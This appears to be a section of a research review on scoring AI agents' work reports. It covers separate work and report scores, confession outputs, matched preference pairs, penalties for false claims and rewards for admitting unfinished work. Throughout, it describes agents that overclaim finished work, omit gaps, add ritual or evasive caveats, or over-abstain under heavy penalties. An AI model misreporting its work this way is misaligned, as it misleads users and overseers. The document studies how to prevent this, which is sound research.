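The hardest case is work that even experts can't check quickly, such as a long mathematical proof or a security audit of a large system. Running the output rarely shows whether it is correct, and an error may go unnoticed for years. Simulated outcomes help only where the developer planted the errors or already knows the answer. A briefing could make raters more willing to accept an unfinished result, but it can't show them whether the finished part is right.

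Claim-by-claim checking can still settle part of the question. An expert might need days to decide whether 240 proofs are correct, but a program can count in seconds how many of them the agent opened. A developer who can't check the proofs can therefore check a claim like "I read 74 of the 240 proofs," and can catch an agent that falsely claims to have read them all.

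## Scoring the report separately from the work

Even when a judge has checked every claim, a single overall score can hide how accurate the report is, because the score also reflects everything else the judge liked or disliked. Developers can instead ask for separate scores for the work and the report, and decide themselves how to combine them. Most of the proposals below have not been tested on agents' work reports. The evidence on how similar scoring works in training comes from image captions, mathematics questions and short programs.

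### Two scores instead of one

Yang and colleagues suggest giving every report on the same work identical credit for the task and using a second score to separate accurate reports from inaccurate ones. The second score has to measure more than the number of false statements. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting import. An accurate correction keeps the claim about the other six and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the false statement, but the user would not learn about the six finished places.

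For the running example, a developer could count three kinds of fault:

| Report | Work | False statements | Gaps left out | Finished work left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 files, admission | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 files, omission | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 files, overclaim | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 files, over-hedged | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 files, accurate claim | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 3-point deduction for each fault, the totals are 6, 3, 0, 3 and 10. The admission now scores highest among the reports on 24 files, and the agent still gains 4 points by reading the other 16.

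This works only if the work score doesn't depend on the report. A rater who judges the work by the closing message will still give the overclaim 8.8 for work. The developer should have one person or program score the work from the trajectory, with the closing message removed, and another score the message. Using different raters also reduces the spillover that Hosking and colleagues saw, in which crowdworkers who noticed one fault marked more of the others.

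The two scores can also train different parts of the run. Smyth and colleagues mention process supervision, which gives feedback on intermediate steps. A developer could similarly apply the report score only to the closing message and the work score only to the steps before it. A good review would then no longer reinforce a false sentence at its end.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows what can go wrong with one overall score. The researchers trained a model to write long image captions, with another model as the judge. When the judge gave each caption a single mark from 0 to 10, false claims fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of what was in the picture. The judge was told to look for good coverage, but also to penalize false claims more than omissions.

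The researchers then had the judge compare each caption with a reference caption, check every difference against the image, and label each error as minor, medium or major. False claims generally counted as major and omissions as medium. The weights on these labels changed what the model learned:

| Weights on minor, medium and major errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
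| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Separate labels let the researchers see the trade-off between false claims and omissions and choose how to balance them, but did not remove the trade-off. A developer who penalized overclaims and ignored omissions would probably get agents that omit more.

Omissions are harder to judge than false claims. When two models judged the same captions, their counts of false claims correlated at 0.54, but their counts of missing facts correlated at only 0.33. Omissions are easier to check in file reviews than in captions, because a program can list the files an agent never opened but not everything worth mentioning in a picture.

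### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a design that adds a second output, a confession, without changing the main answer's score. The developer instructs the model to write the confession after it has answered. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

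During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. Nothing the model confesses affects the reward for its main answer.

Suppose the agent in the running example overclaims to a rater who can't see its work. It gets 8.8 for the closing message, then confesses that it skipped 16 files and also earns the full reward for honesty. Under a single score, telling the truth would have lowered its score by 2.8 points. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes OpenAI researchers acknowledging that a model that behaved badly "can collect the reward for turning itself in while still keeping the original reward".

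The agent therefore still receives as much reward for overclaiming as it did before. A user who reads only the closing message is still misled, so the developer would have to show users the confession or use it to correct the message. If users then rated runs with unwelcome confessions lower, and the developer trained on those ratings, training would again penalise the agent for candour.

The judge scoring a confession may lack information about what the model did. OpenAI doesn't require labels for whether the model complied. It rewards a structured account backed by evidence, assuming that a truthful account is usually easier to write than an invented one the judge would accept. A developer doesn't need this assumption for file coverage, because a program can compare the confession with the trajectory.

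### How to collect matched pairs

Preference data for agents usually compare different runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), for example, builds a benchmark for reward models by pairing a strong trajectory with a lower-ranked one. Such pairs can teach a reward model to recognize better work. But they can also teach it to mark down admissions, which tend to accompany weaker work. A set of matched pairs would avoid this, and for file reviews a developer could collect one as follows:

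1. Take several hundred reviews by agents, half of them complete and half incomplete. Have a program list the files each agent opened.
2. Have a language model write two closing messages for each review, with the same defects in the same words. Only the sentence on coverage differs. For the running example, one version reads "I read 24 of the 40 files, but not the 16 in the export and notification folders." The other reads "I read all 40 files, including the 16 in the export and notification folders." The model writes both versions afresh, so that neither stands out as the edited one.
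3. Have a person confirm that one message in each pair is accurate, that the other is false, and that nothing else differs. For a complete review, the claim to have read all 40 files is the accurate one.
4. Vary which message appears first, and whether the sentence on coverage opens or closes the message. Show each rater a given review only once.
5. Show one group of raters only the messages. Tell a second group, "Both reports describe the same review. The log shows that the agent opened 24 of the 40 files."
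6. Ask every rater which report they would rather receive, and then, on a separate screen, which is more accurate.

On incomplete reviews, comparing the two groups would show how much of the preference for an overclaim comes from believing it and how much from disliking the admission of unfinished work. Suppose 65% of the first group would rather receive the overclaim, as would 55% of the second group, who know it is false. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the overclaim leads by about 0.62 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. The 0.20 reflects dislike of the admission, and the other 0.42 comes from believing the claim. For training, the developer should use the second group's answers about accuracy rather than their preferences, which would pass the dislike on to the agent.

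Each review appears once with an admission and once with a claim of completion, so an admission gives a reward model no evidence of poor work.

The set includes complete reviews because, without them, the admission would always be the accurate report, and a reward model would learn to prefer it even after a full review. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete reviews, each wording wins half the time, so a reward model that receives only the messages learns no preference. To learn which wording is accurate, it also needs some of the record, even if only a line such as "files opened: 24 of 40".

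No one is known to have built a set like this. Advani's rewritten closing messages come close, but Advani used them only to test LLM judges. Yang and colleagues annotated work reports that could provide material for a larger set. They recorded the evidence against each false or unsupported claim, so someone could correct those claims and pair each corrected report with the original. These pairs would contain the overclaims agents make in practice, which are often subtler than a wrong file count.

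### Charging for false claims

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule for questions that a model may not be able to answer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore never scores worse than one that admits ignorance, and sometimes scores better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems.

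Their alternative is to announce a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 - t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 - 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, the same answer would lose a point on average, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

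Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold and to add it to established benchmarks instead of creating special tests for honesty. If the penalty is hidden, the best choice between guessing and abstaining depends on a number the model isn't given. If the threshold is stated, the best policy, whatever its value, is to answer only when confidence exceeds it.

For a work report, the instruction could be: "Say that a part of the task is finished only if you are more than 75% sure. A true statement earns 1 point, a false one loses 3, and admitting that a part is unfinished scores 0." Suppose the task is to read 40 files and each file counts as a part. An agent that reads 24 and admits it didn't read the rest scores 24. If it instead claims to have read all 40 and is caught on every false claim, it scores 24 - 16 × 3 = -24. An agent that reads all 40 and says so scores 40. The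 developer has to fix the list of parts in advance, or agents could gain points by dividing easy work into many small claims.

The rule assumes that the grader knows which answers are wrong. An agent that has skipped a file knows that it has, so whether it gains by claiming otherwise depends on the chance of detection. If an undetected false claim earns 1 point, the earlier break-even formula, g/(g + l), gives a detection rate of 1 - t, because g is 1 and l is t/(1 - t). A threshold of 0.5 therefore deters known false claims only if the grader catches more than half of them, while a threshold of 0.75 requires more than 25% and one of 0.9 more than 10%. A higher threshold also increases the penalty for false alarms. At t = 0.9, a false alarm turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 9, so at FaithDetector's false-alarm rate a truthful claim would lose about 0.22 points on average.

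Heavy penalties can also make a model say it doesn't know things it does know. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before this training, about 70% of its answers were correct. In the two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems, though it would have done better to keep answering the ones it was surest of. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

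An agent trained with too high a penalty could likewise stop reporting anything as finished. It is less likely to withhold a count of files, which it can check in its own record, than a claim that a repair works, which it can rarely be sure of.

### When admitting pays too well

Developers could also give a bonus for admitting unfinished work. Suppose full work is worth 10, partial work is worth 6, and reading the last 16 files lowers the agent's reward by 2, for instance because training penalizes long runs. Finishing then earns 10 - 2 = 8, and stopping early with an admission earns 6 plus the bonus. The bonus must stay below 2, or the agent does at least as well by stopping early and admitting it.

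In general, the bonus must be smaller than the extra value of finishing minus the extra effort it takes. If reading the remaining files took 3.5 units of effort, the limit would be 0.5. A fixed bonus that is safe on short reviews could therefore make an agent give up on long ones.

The limit on the bonus is also lower when raters can't check the work. If an unchecked claim of a full review scores 8.8, as before, an agent that finishes the review earns only 6.8 once effort is subtracted, so the bonus must stay below 0.8. A bonus that small does little to deter overclaiming. A bonus of 0.5 would lower the break-even chance of detection in the earlier example from 41% to 34%.

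Giving the same bonus for every accurate report removes the limit. An agent then gets the bonus whether it finishes or stops, as long as it reports truthfully, so the bonus doesn't affect that choice. This again requires someone to check the claims. OpenAI's reward for admitting failure on impossible tasks avoids the problem differently, because the agent couldn't have finished those tasks anyway. But it risks teaching the agent to treat difficult tasks as impossible.

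Even a bonus that goes only to verified admissions can produce false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to say whether a program was correct or buggy. The models earned a fixed reward for "correct" without proof, but "buggy" earned a reward only if they supplied an input on which the program failed. The researchers compared the average reward for trying to prove a bug in a faulty program, at the models' initial success rate, with the fixed reward. These are the shares of correct programs that the models called correct:

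| Model | Before training | Proving a bug worth twice as much | Proving a bug worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At three times the reward, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, although this could never earn them a reward. They had applied what they learned from the faulty programs to the correct ones. There was only one run for each combination of model and reward. Still, a developer who sets the reward for admissions too high might get agents that report gaps in finished reviews, even if such reports earn no reward.

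A developer may need a large reward for accurate reports only at first, and might reduce it once agents report reliably. In a similar case, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles, initially rewarding it only for answers it could prove, then switching to a reward that made unproven answers attractive. The model still gave the honest answer to at least 67% of the test puzzles. When they used the second reward from the start, the share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

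### Ritual caveats and the penalty for hedging

If a scorer only checks whether a report contains an admission, an agent can get credit by ending every report with "Some files may not have been fully covered". Suppose half of all reviews are incomplete, and the sentence appears in 95% of reports on incomplete reviews and 90% of reports on complete ones. A user who reads it should raise their estimate that the review is incomplete from 50% to about 51%. The scorer would give this almost useless sentence the same credit as a list of unread folders. Scorers should therefore reward an admission for what it lets the user do next, and deduct points for caveats about work the agent finished.

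A limitations section can also be specific but evasive. An agent might truthfully report that it did not measure the payments service's speed, test older browsers or review the documentation, and never mention the 16 unread files. Counting the limitations would reward this report, and checking each one would find no errors. The scorer instead has to list what the user asked for and the agent did not do, then check whether the report includes the most serious gaps.

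Yang and colleagues suggest a format that would make this easier, in which the agent states what it established, under what conditions, and what remains to be checked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. In their rewritten report, the agent still describes the successful test, but discloses that the client was simulated and adds that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

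Developers may want to penalize cautious language to discourage empty caveats. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes such a penalty because a caption model can avoid errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". A program searches each caption for phrases on a fixed list, including "about", "may be", "appears" and "hard to tell". It allows one such phrase for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. Two extra phrases reduce the reward by about 18%, and five by about 39%.

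The penalty achieved its purpose. Without it, hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words, while the numbers of false claims and missing facts changed little. But the program counts a phrase whether or not the doubt is justified. Consider an 80-word work report, too short for a free hedge, that includes these sentences:

> The refund total appears wrong, but I could not run the payment system to confirm it. The retry code may be unsafe. It is hard to tell whether anything still uses the export folder.

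All three doubts could be warranted, but they would reduce a score of 6 to about 4.4. An agent could recover the lost points by deleting the doubts or stating them as facts. The penalty falls on candour about things the agent could not establish. It would not apply to a precise admission about coverage, such as "I did not open the 16 files", because that contains no phrase on the list.

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* uses a better rule, counting a hedge as an error only if the image clearly settles the question. A checker that can see the trajectory could apply this rule to work reports. It would deduct points for "I read about half of the files", because the log gives the exact number, but not for expressing doubt about the refund total if the agent had no way to run the payment system.
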